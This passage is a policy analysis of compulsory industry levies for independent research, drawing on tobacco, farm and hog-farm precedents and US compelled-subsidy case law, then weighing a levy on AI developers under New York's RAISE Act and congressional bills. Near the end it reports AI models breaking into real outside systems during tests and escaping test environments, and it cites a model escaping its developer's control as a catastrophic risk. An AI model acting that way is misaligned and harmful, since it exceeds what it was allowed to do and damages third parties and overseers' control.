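| Health Effects Institute | Exhaust pollutes the air, but the effects of particular pollutants were uncertain | The carmakers and the EPA |

None of the five required a court to find that an industry had broken the law. At least three also did not require proof that the payers' products were harmful, so if the argument is that no industry will pay before harm is proved, it is wrong.

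But these examples are less encouraging than their number suggests, because some of the payers benefit from the research. Beef producers voted for their levy because they expected to gain from it, and studies have typically estimated that farm levies return $2 to $10 for every dollar spent. Insurers can use research on which treatments work. An industry is much more likely to resist paying for research that might lead to restrictions on its main product.

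Italy's charge on drug companies is the most useful precedent. Legislators imposed it without first finding that the companies had done anything wrong, and it funded independent trials, which can reduce a company's sales. But drug companies were already heavily regulated and sold much of what they made to the public health system, so the government had unusual power over them.

Britain's case shows how long voluntary funding can delay a compulsory levy. The Gambling Act of 2005 gave ministers the power to impose one, but they left it unused for almost 20 years while companies donated to research and treatment, even though few people doubted that gambling could do serious harm.

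### Hog farms and the price of consent

An industry may ask for protection from liability in return for paying early, as a dispute over American hog farms shows. The EPA wanted a national study of air pollution from large livestock farms. It offered farms that joined a limited release from liability for past and continuing violations of air pollution laws. Among other conditions, each farm had to pay $2,500 toward the study.

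According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Pork Board set aside $6 million from the compulsory pork levy to pay this charge for more than 1,800 hog farms. A coalition of family-farm groups objected. In October 2006 an administrative judge ruled that the spending was unlawful and against public policy. Two months later the judge refused to block it during an appeal, and the board spent the money as planned.

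The farms paid for research before anyone had measured their pollution properly, as supporters of an early levy want companies to do. But they got legal protection in exchange, and the money came from a levy on all pork producers. The government can't know what that protection is worth when the research is meant to find out how much harm the companies are doing. A legislature that imposes a fee doesn't have to offer legal protection in return.

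### Paying for someone else's speech

A settlement needs the payer's consent, and the tobacco companies waived constitutional objections when they settled. A tax or fee needs neither consent nor proof of harm, but in the United States a levy that pays for speech can conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The legal problem is called a compelled subsidy, a forced payment for speech that the payer objects to. The main principle dates from 1977, when the Supreme Court held that public school teachers could be required to pay a union for bargaining on their behalf but not for unrelated political causes. In 1990 the Court applied the same approach to lawyers' compulsory bar dues, which could pay for disciplining lawyers but not for unrelated political campaigns.

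For businesses, the question arose in cases about farm advertising. In 1997 the Court allowed a levy to pay for advertising California peaches, nectarines and other tree fruit, because the advertising was part of a wider system in which growers cooperated under federal rules instead of competing freely. The Court later considered a levy on mushrooms.

#### United Foods, 2001

A 1990 law let a council of mushroom producers and importers charge up to one cent a pound for promotion, research and information. Most of the money went to advertising mushrooms in general. United Foods, a large Tennessee grower, stopped paying in 1996 because it wanted to tell shoppers that its own brand was better.

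The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company by six votes to three. Mushroom growers did not have to cooperate in any way beyond paying the levy, so the program consisted almost entirely of the advertising that the levy funded. The government argued that the advertisements served the program's purposes, but the Court thought that the limits from the earlier cases would mean nothing if speech could be "germane to itself".

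Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the levy was ordinary economic regulation, and he found it odd that heavier regulation would have made it constitutional. He had a point, because the government might have been allowed to make mushroom companies pay for advertising if it had also controlled how many mushrooms each could sell, but not if it left them free to decide.

The government also argued that the advertisements were its own speech, but the Court left that question for another case because the government had raised it too late.

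#### Johanns, 2005

The answer came from a very similar levy on cattle. Sellers pay $1 per animal, and part of the money funded the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." In fiscal 2000 the national beef board collected over $48 million and spent more than $29 million of it on domestic promotion. Some ranchers objected that promoting beef in general made it harder for them to argue that American grain-fed beef was better than imports.

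The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) upheld the levy by six votes to three. Five justices agreed that the advertisements were government speech, and people have no constitutional right to avoid paying for that. Three facts about control persuaded them:

1. Congress and the Secretary of Agriculture had set the overall message.
2. The Secretary could remove any member of the committee that designed the campaigns.
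3. Department officials reviewed every advertisement and had the final say over every word.

It made no difference that the money came from cattle sellers instead of taxpayers in general. The majority did accept that payers might still have a case if an advertisement seemed to come from them. Many of the beef advertisements carried the line "Funded by America's Beef Producers", but the Court thought this was too general to link the advertisements to any particular rancher.

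Justice Souter, in dissent, thought the government should at least have to identify itself as the speaker. Voters can hardly hold officials responsible for a message if they think ranchers wrote it. This seems like a good rule for any levy that pays for government advertising, whether or not the Constitution requires it.

#### Shewry, 2004 and 2005

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard raised the same question when they sued over anti-smoking advertisements that California was funding with part of its 1988 cigarette tax. The advertisements attacked the industry. In one, cigarettes rain down on children in a schoolyard while a voice says, "We have to sell cigarettes to your kids." The campaign cost $25 million, but the companies had paid only about $2,800 of that because wholesalers paid most of the tax.

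The companies accepted that California could tax cigarettes and that it could run the same advertisements with money from general taxes. They objected only to the direct link between the cigarette tax and the advertisements.

In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Shewry* (2005), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim by two votes to one. The majority said the case depended on how far the government controlled the message, and the state health department was responsible for these advertisements and put its name on them. It reasoned that if paying a special tax gave a company a veto, truck makers could block messages about highway safety. The court had first ruled in 2004 and kept its decision after *Johanns*. The Supreme Court declined to review it in February 2006, according to *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. Shewry* from the Washington Legal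 Foundation, which had backed the companies.

The dissenting judge, Stephen Trott, saw a difference between making ranchers pay to promote beef and making an industry pay for its own destruction. He warned that governments would use the same kind of charge against other groups. Alabama had already charged abortion providers for state materials that favored childbirth, and a federal court there had ruled against the fee in 2003.

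Trott's warning is more convincing as a political argument than as a legal one. After Johanns, it is hard to see why government speech that criticizes an industry should need a different source of money from government speech that promotes it. But someone who likes California's anti-tobacco advertisements should expect to dislike some of the messages that other states use this power to fund. The Ninth Circuit did recognize some limits. For example, a government could not design a tax to suppress an industry's own speech.

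### Why independence makes a levy harder to defend

The government won both Johanns and Shewry because it controlled the message. A levy for independent work is supposed to prevent such control. The more independent a fund is of officials, the harder it is for the government to claim the fund's speech as its own.

The Ninth Circuit said the result might be different if a government controlled the advertising in name but in practice left it to a group representing only part of the population. Giving the companies control would be the most obvious example, but a board of public health campaigners might be open to the same objection.

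If Congress had created the American Legacy Foundation with a tax, a court could have ruled either way on a challenge to it. Elected officials hold six of the foundation's eleven board seats, which would have helped the government. But no official has to approve the wording of its advertisements, as the Secretary of Agriculture does for beef advertisements. Because the companies had signed the settlement, Lorillard had to argue instead about the meaning of "vilification" in that agreement.

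The FDA's youth campaigns are much safer legally, because a federal agency runs them. They are also easier for an administration to change or stop, as the layoffs of 2025 showed. A legislature that wants an independent body to criticize companies in advertisements may therefore have to choose whether to protect it from politicians or from lawsuits.

The choice is peculiar to American law. Britain and Italy did not have to satisfy the First Amendment when they designed their levies.

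### How far the problem reaches research

Research also raises the problem, because scientists publish papers and publishing is speech. But the problem is less serious than with advertising, because nobody knows beforehand what a clinical trial will find, so someone who pays for one is not paying for a fixed message.

The history of the mushroom levy suggests that research is a safer use of a levy. The 1990 law had always allowed the council to spend money on research, and the law survived the company's victory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the council reduced the levy in 2001 and moved the money to other work, including research on the health and nutritional value of mushrooms. The Agricultural Marketing Service's *Mushroom Promotion, Research, and Consumer Information Order; Section 610 Review* (2007) found 125 producers and 19 importers still covered by the program.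 By then the levy paid for nutrition research, training for food-service workers, information for the industry and sales support for shops.

The levy still exists, and USDA (2025) approved a 36% increase from October 2025. Its survival is only modest evidence, because Johanns may have made the advertising lawful again too, and growers are unlikely to object to nutrition research that helps sell mushrooms. A company that had to pay for studies of its own product's dangers would have more reason to sue.

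In such a lawsuit, the government could not easily rely on Johanns. University researchers' freedom to publish under the tobacco fee, and disclaimers like the one Michigan's center uses, protect scientific independence but also make it hard to call a paper government speech. In a 2000 case about student fees, the University of Wisconsin had said that the speech it funded was not its own, so the Supreme Court began its analysis with the compelled-subsidy cases.

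That case also offers a better defense. The Court let the university charge students for speech that some of them disliked, provided it distributed the money without favoring particular viewpoints. A research fund can do much the same by awarding grants on scientific merit and letting researchers publish whatever they find, which also makes the research credible. The levy would be harder to defend in court if the fund supported only studies likely to embarrass the companies.

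A second defense is that the research serves a wider system of regulation. The mushroom levy failed because it had no such system behind it, but the tobacco fee pays for the FDA's regulation of tobacco as well as the science behind it. This defense may have become less reliable since 2018, when the Supreme Court overruled its 1977 decision on union fees and held in *Janus v. AFSCME* that public employees do not have to pay a union even for bargaining. The case did not overturn the rulings on lawyers or farm levies, but judges may now be stricter about any forced payment for private speech.

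The legally safest method is to put the tax into the general budget and fund research through an ordinary appropriation. Even the tobacco companies in Shewry accepted that general tax money could have paid for advertisements attacking them. But legislators can then spend the money on something else, as most states did with their settlement payments. A fee reserved for research is harder to divert, though it gives the companies slightly more to challenge in court. For research, unlike advertising, that legal risk looks small enough to accept.

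## Charging AI developers for independent safety research

New York will charge AI developers a compulsory fee under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The money will go to a regulator, not to researchers. Other proposals would also make AI companies pay, but few would fund independent safety research.

### What New York's fee covers

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, as enacted, makes "large frontier developers" pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They can't develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share.

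The state's Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, works out each company's share of the AI fee. The fee pays for a new office inside the department that will collect companies' safety reports.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act doesn't specify in proportion to what. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies registered, equal shares would be $1.25 million each. If the department charged in proportion to revenue, a company with half the group's revenue would owe $5 million. The department would also have to decide whether to count all of a company's revenue, since Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertising.

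A company that doesn't pay on time faces a penalty equal to what it owes, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The law firm Davis Polk also reports a fine of $1,000 a day, but the statute applies it only to missing or false disclosure statements. The ban on operating without paying is a much stronger threat than either penalty. It works like the rule that makes it illegal to sell a cigarette if its maker hasn't paid the FDA's fee.

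The section on the fee does not mention research. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report, which can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of these models, so it could arguably bill companies for some testing. But a research program would be hard to justify as an administrative cost. The first bills will probably be small, because the office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

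New York is paying for research separately. On November 10, 2026, it launched a center at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems independently, the same day it opened a portal for developers to register. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) describes a group of more than 80 scientists who will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project. The center's $55 million in funding combines a $30 million donation led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, with $25 million from the state university system, according to Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026).

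The center will also help the new office review companies' safety plans, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If the office paid for that help, it might be able to pass the cost on to developers, who would then indirectly fund independent researchers. The act neither requires this nor clearly forbids it.

### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Congress's three serious bills on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

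Their comparison mentions no fee on developers and no research fund. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions fines, but no such fee or fund. Summaries can leave out a funding clause, so the bills may still have one. But their main purpose is to regulate models, and a fee modeled on New York's would pay only for the regulators.

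The bills could still make companies spend money on outside scrutiny. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It also required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An audited company normally chooses and pays its auditor, so these rules compel the spending but leave the company much of the control that a levy is supposed to remove.

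Another draft bill does include fees. Roll Call reports that the bill would authorize $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, along with any fees from licensing independent verification organizations. Those organizations would pay the fees and presumably pass the cost on to developers. The center's powers would end after three years, whereas the FDA's tobacco fee has no end date.

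### Proposals for a fund or a tax

The proposal closest to an independent research levy is a pooled fund for outside safety assessments. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would pick and pay the assessors. An assessor who worked with only one company would have to rotate to another after a set period.

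Koivula and Tlaie worry about a repeat of Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. Their fund would deal with that problem, but companies would contribute voluntarily and could stop, as Philip Morris International did after paying 42% of what it had announced. Capital spending is also a poor basis for a levy on a company that rents most of its computing power, because rent counts as an operating cost.

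Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would raise far more money for a different purpose. It would impose a one-time tax of half the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% a year for direct payments to Americans and programs such as health care, education and housing. One of its seven commissioners would represent AI safety expertise, but the bill's summary mentions no money set aside for safety research.

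Even a tiny part of that tax would fund a research program. At the same valuations, a tax of 0.1% of the companies' stock would raise $14 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would provide $700 million, almost exactly the size of the FDA's tobacco fee. But a research fund that kept the stock would gain when the companies did well, which would give it a reason to be lenient with them, so the fund would need to sell the stock quickly and invest in something else.

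Legislatures could also tax training data, computing power or each use of a model, but none of these taxes would guarantee that researchers get any of the money. A tax on data would charge companies for something only loosely related to danger. A tax on computing power would match the risk better, because the most capable models usually take the most computing to train, but it would collect little from models that have dangerous abilities and need little computing to train.

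Unlike a levy, a tax credit for safety research would make the public pay part of the bill and let the companies choose the projects and decide what to publish. A credit might increase the amount of safety research and would be much easier to pass, but it would not make the research independent.

### What companies fund voluntarily

AI companies already fund some outside safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, has an AI Safety Fund that draws on both company money and philanthropy. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support all the assessors that governments and the public were asking for.

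In 2026 two companies went further and let outside evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's employees. It compared these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

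OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are better than anything the tobacco industry offered voluntarily, because they give outsiders a close look at the product. The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though, because a bank can't choose its examiners, negotiate what they examine, or decline to have them back. An evaluator who wants to keep this access has a reason not to fight a redaction. METR works with both companies, so losing the trust of one could also hurt its relationship with the other.

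Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued for a law requiring independent monitors at every company. Companies could then not refuse to take part. Someone would still have to choose and pay the monitors, and a levy could fund both.

### What a levy would raise

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. A 0.1% levy would have raised $17 million that quarter, or $68 million a year if revenue held steady. This is more than twice the combined annual funding of the seven federal tobacco research centers, and more than the whole budget announced for New York's center.

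The levy would have increased Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million that quarter by 3%. At 1%, Anthropic alone would have paid $170 million for the quarter, or $680 million a year, which is nearly as much as the FDA collects from the entire tobacco industry.

The FDA's method is to fix the total and divide it among the companies. Suppose Anthropic's competitors had $33 billion in revenue between them that quarter, for a total of $50 billion, and Congress fixed the levy at $50 million a quarter. Anthropic would owe 34% of it, which is the same $17 million. The two methods give different results once revenues change:

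| | Starting point | All revenues double | All revenues halve | Only Anthropic's doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by a 0.1% levy | $50 million | $100 million | $25 million | $67 million |
| Anthropic's part | $17 million | $34 million | $8.5 million | $34 million |
| Raised by a fixed total | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Anthropic's part | $17 million | $17 million | $17 million | $25.4 million |

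A fixed total suited an industry with falling sales, but AI revenue has been growing so fast that a fixed total would soon be a trivial share of it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. If Congress had set a total then equal to 0.1% of the industry's revenue, and the other companies had grown as quickly as Anthropic, the levy would now take less than 0.01% of that revenue.

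A percentage has the opposite weakness, because researchers would lose funding in a slump. The simplest solution is probably a percentage with a minimum total. In the example above, a 0.1% levy with a minimum of $40 million a quarter would raise $100 million if revenues doubled and $40 million if they halved.

Legislators should also avoid selling the future payments to investors. Washington State did this with its tobacco payments, and its forecasters badly misjudged the decline of cigarettes, even though it was slow. Nobody could confidently forecast 20 years of income from companies whose revenue can grow twelvefold in a single year.

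### Models outside the levy

The 99.05% market-share rule that ended the foundation's payments would work even worse for AI. If the paying companies had 99.5% of a US market worth $200 billion a year, the payments would stop once other companies added $900 million in annual sales. A successful newcomer could do that in months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also make the market share hard to measure. The Record reported in November 2026 on a study by two House committee chairs that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models. A company that runs a free model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing. If the rule counted revenue, the companies paying the levy could therefore appear to have nearly the whole market while much of the actual use moved elsewhere, and nobody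 would have the figures needed to count use instead.

A levy set as a percentage of revenue would not need a market-share rule. As customers left the paying companies, payments would fall with those companies' sales instead of stopping. Free or foreign models would still have an unfair advantage because they would be exempt, as discount cigarettes did. But at 0.1%, the price difference would be too small to matter much.

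New York's fee would miss many open-weight models. Because the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, a company that only sells access to another developer's model appears to owe nothing. A foreign developer that gives its models away may also avoid the fee by earning less than $500 million. A levy could cover some of this use by charging cloud companies that host open-weight models for paying customers, but it could not cover people who run the models on their own machines.

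The FDA's tobacco fee has a fixed list of product types, which is why e-cigarette makers don't pay it. New York's law doesn't name companies or products, but its two thresholds are fixed numbers, and over time one could become too broad and the other too narrow. As the industry grows, more companies will pass $500 million in revenue. As training becomes more efficient, a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations might need only 5 × 10²⁵, and its developer would then owe nothing for a model that was just as capable. The new office can recommend changes in its yearly reports, but the legislature would have to pass them. It would be better to let the regulator adjust the thresholds within limits.

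### Research that names a company

A ban on vilification like the one imposed on the foundation would harm AI safety research far more than it harmed anti-smoking advertising. The foundation could attack "Big Tobacco" in general, but an evaluator has to name the company. A report that an unnamed model broke into an outside computer in three out of ten tests is almost useless to customers and regulators, who need to know which model it was.

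Careful research would probably survive a lawsuit, as the foundation's advertisements did, but defending it would be expensive. A small research group without the foundation's reserves might leave out a company's name, or not study the company at all, to avoid being sued.

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some details private, because a paper could reveal a trade secret or give attackers a method that still works. The RAISE Act has a sensible rule for the documents that companies publish themselves. A company may redact them for reasons such as trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A levy could apply the same rule to the research it funds, with someone other than the company deciding disputes. The law should also stop companies that pay the levy from suing the fund over its conclusions,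 except under ordinary defamation law.

### Access, computing power and experts

Shops sold most of what tobacco researchers studied. AI researchers can pay to use a released model, but they can't see its inner workings unless the developer allows it, and they can't test an unreleased model at all. Much of the danger may come from models that companies use only internally.

A levy law would need to give researchers a right of access as well as funding. The RAISE Act's duties are mainly to publish documents and report to the state, not to open a model to university scientists. The act makes large developers send New York a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis to protect the companies' secrets, along with a protected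 way for assessors to report interference.

Computing power is easier to obtain, because a fund can buy it or a government can supply it, as New York plans to do through Empire AI. But it is expensive, and a fund would have to rent much of it from companies that pay the levy or have invested in developers that do. A developer that gave researchers computing time instead of cash would gain some control over the research, since it could see what they were running and might withdraw the offer.

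Finding independent experts would be harder. Many of the people who understand these models best work for the developers or used to. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their company stock for some time, and that assessors may hope for a job at a company they have examined. A rule as strict as the foundation's ban on grantees who took tobacco money would exclude a large part of the field, and it might exclude most universities if it applied to whole institutions.

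A narrower rule could bar people from evaluating a company whose stock they hold or whose money they have taken recently, while letting them study its competitors. The rule would have to measure holdings in dollars rather than percentages, because someone who owned a thousandth of 1% of a $1 trillion company would have $10 million at stake. The fund would also have to pay well. The draft bill that Roll Call described would let CAISI pay important technical experts more than usual, and a separate nonprofit would have even more freedom on pay.

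### Who should hold the money

Legislators could divert levy money that went into a general budget, as most states did with their tobacco settlement money. Money held by a regulator would be vulnerable to a hostile administration, as the FDA's tobacco center was in 2025. The three bills in Congress would all put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary also answers to the president.

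A separate nonprofit with its own endowment would be the hardest to interfere with, but also the least able to get access to models, since it would have no legal power over the companies. It may be best for a regulator to collect the levy and enforce access, and for an independent body to choose the projects by peer review and hold enough in reserve to survive a few years of low funding. In the United States, funding research on its merits would also make the levy easier to defend as constitutional.

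### The case for a levy, and the objections

Developers now largely decide which outsiders get access to their models and how much those outsiders can publish. Under a levy, developers would still pay for the research but no longer choose it. A levy would also fund research that competitors could use for free, such as studies of how models deceive their users. Even a well-meaning company has little reason to fund such work alone.

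The most serious objection to a levy is that independent researchers lack access more than they lack money. With $500 million a year and no access, they might publish many papers about released models and learn little about the most dangerous ones. This is a good reason to include a right of access in the law, but a weaker reason to reject a levy, because outsiders with access still need salaries and computing time, and today they often depend on the companies or a few donors for both.

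Another objection is that nobody can yet measure the harm from AI, because some of the worst outcomes people fear have not happened and may never happen. A levy to compensate victims would have to wait for that measurement, but Italy's charge on drug companies shows that a levy can fund research without it.

But uncertainty makes such a fund harder to supervise. The foundation could check whether fewer teenagers smoked, whereas nobody can count the disasters that safety research prevents. A fund without a clear subject might drift toward work that is respectable and harmless to the companies, as the Council for Tobacco Research did. The law could limit this by defining the subject, possibly starting from the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, if a model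 helped create a weapon such as a biological one, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

Companies might also cut their own safety research in response. If a developer spent $100 million a year on it and cut that by the full $68 million it owed under the levy, total spending would not rise. The public would get more independent research but less from the people with the best access. A law could let companies deduct some of their own safety spending from the levy, but that would give them a reason to label ordinary product work as safety research, so it is probably better to accept some cuts.

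AI developers could also threaten to leave, since they can move more easily than tobacco farms or breweries. A state that taxed them by office location might lose them. New York's law instead applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a developer in California or London pays if it sells there. It would have to give up its New York customers to avoid the charge, which makes no sense for 0.1%. Sanders's bill includes rules against moving offshore because companies would have a strong reason to avoid a tax of half their stock.

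Congress could instead pay for the research out of general taxes. The $100 million a year for CAISI in the draft bill is more than a 0.1% levy would raise from Anthropic, and general funding would avoid most of the arguments about who pays. But Congress has to renew such funding every year, so a levy would be steadier, provided the law also protected the people who spend the money.

### Whether incidents and lawsuits supply the pressure

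Tobacco companies agreed to pay because more than 40 states were suing them. AI companies may now face a different pressure. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a hack by an OpenAI model led to a House bill in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. When Representative Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI outline in November, she complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

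Legislators responded to these incidents within weeks or months, whereas Congress took 45 years after the Surgeon General's report to give the FDA power over cigarettes. But the legislators mostly proposed audits, emergency powers and fines. Such incidents make people want the next one prevented, and funding research is a slow way to do that.

Lawsuits have produced money, but not for safety research. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies of their books. The money was for the copyright owners. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's annual revenue, at its recent level, would take about 22 years to raise as much. Families have also sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT. These cases could end in payments to the families or changes to the product. A settlement could in principle include a research fund, as the flight attendants' settlement did,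 but the fund would probably pay for research on chatbots and mental health rather than on the catastrophic risks that the new laws cover.

States sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, but nobody has an equivalent claim against AI developers yet. If an AI model hacks a company, the company can sue for its own losses, but those are small compared with a state's Medicaid bills, and nobody can sue for a disaster that hasn't happened. The RAISE Act also gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

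AI companies may be easier to persuade than cigarette makers were. Senator Adam Schiff wrote that the biggest of them are "clamoring for regulation", and the summary of Sanders's bill quotes proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic for public funds that would hold a stake in AI. Their support could make a levy possible without a lawsuit, much as Philip Morris's support helped the Tobacco Control Act. They might ask for something in return, such as protection from liability, which the hog farms got for $2,500 each. Legislators should refuse, because the value of that protection would depend on what the research found.

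The SAFE AI draft would increase the pressure by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That could eventually create the kind of legal risk that led the tobacco companies to negotiate. But most of the draft's measures would not apply for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, many would not take effect until the second half of 2028.
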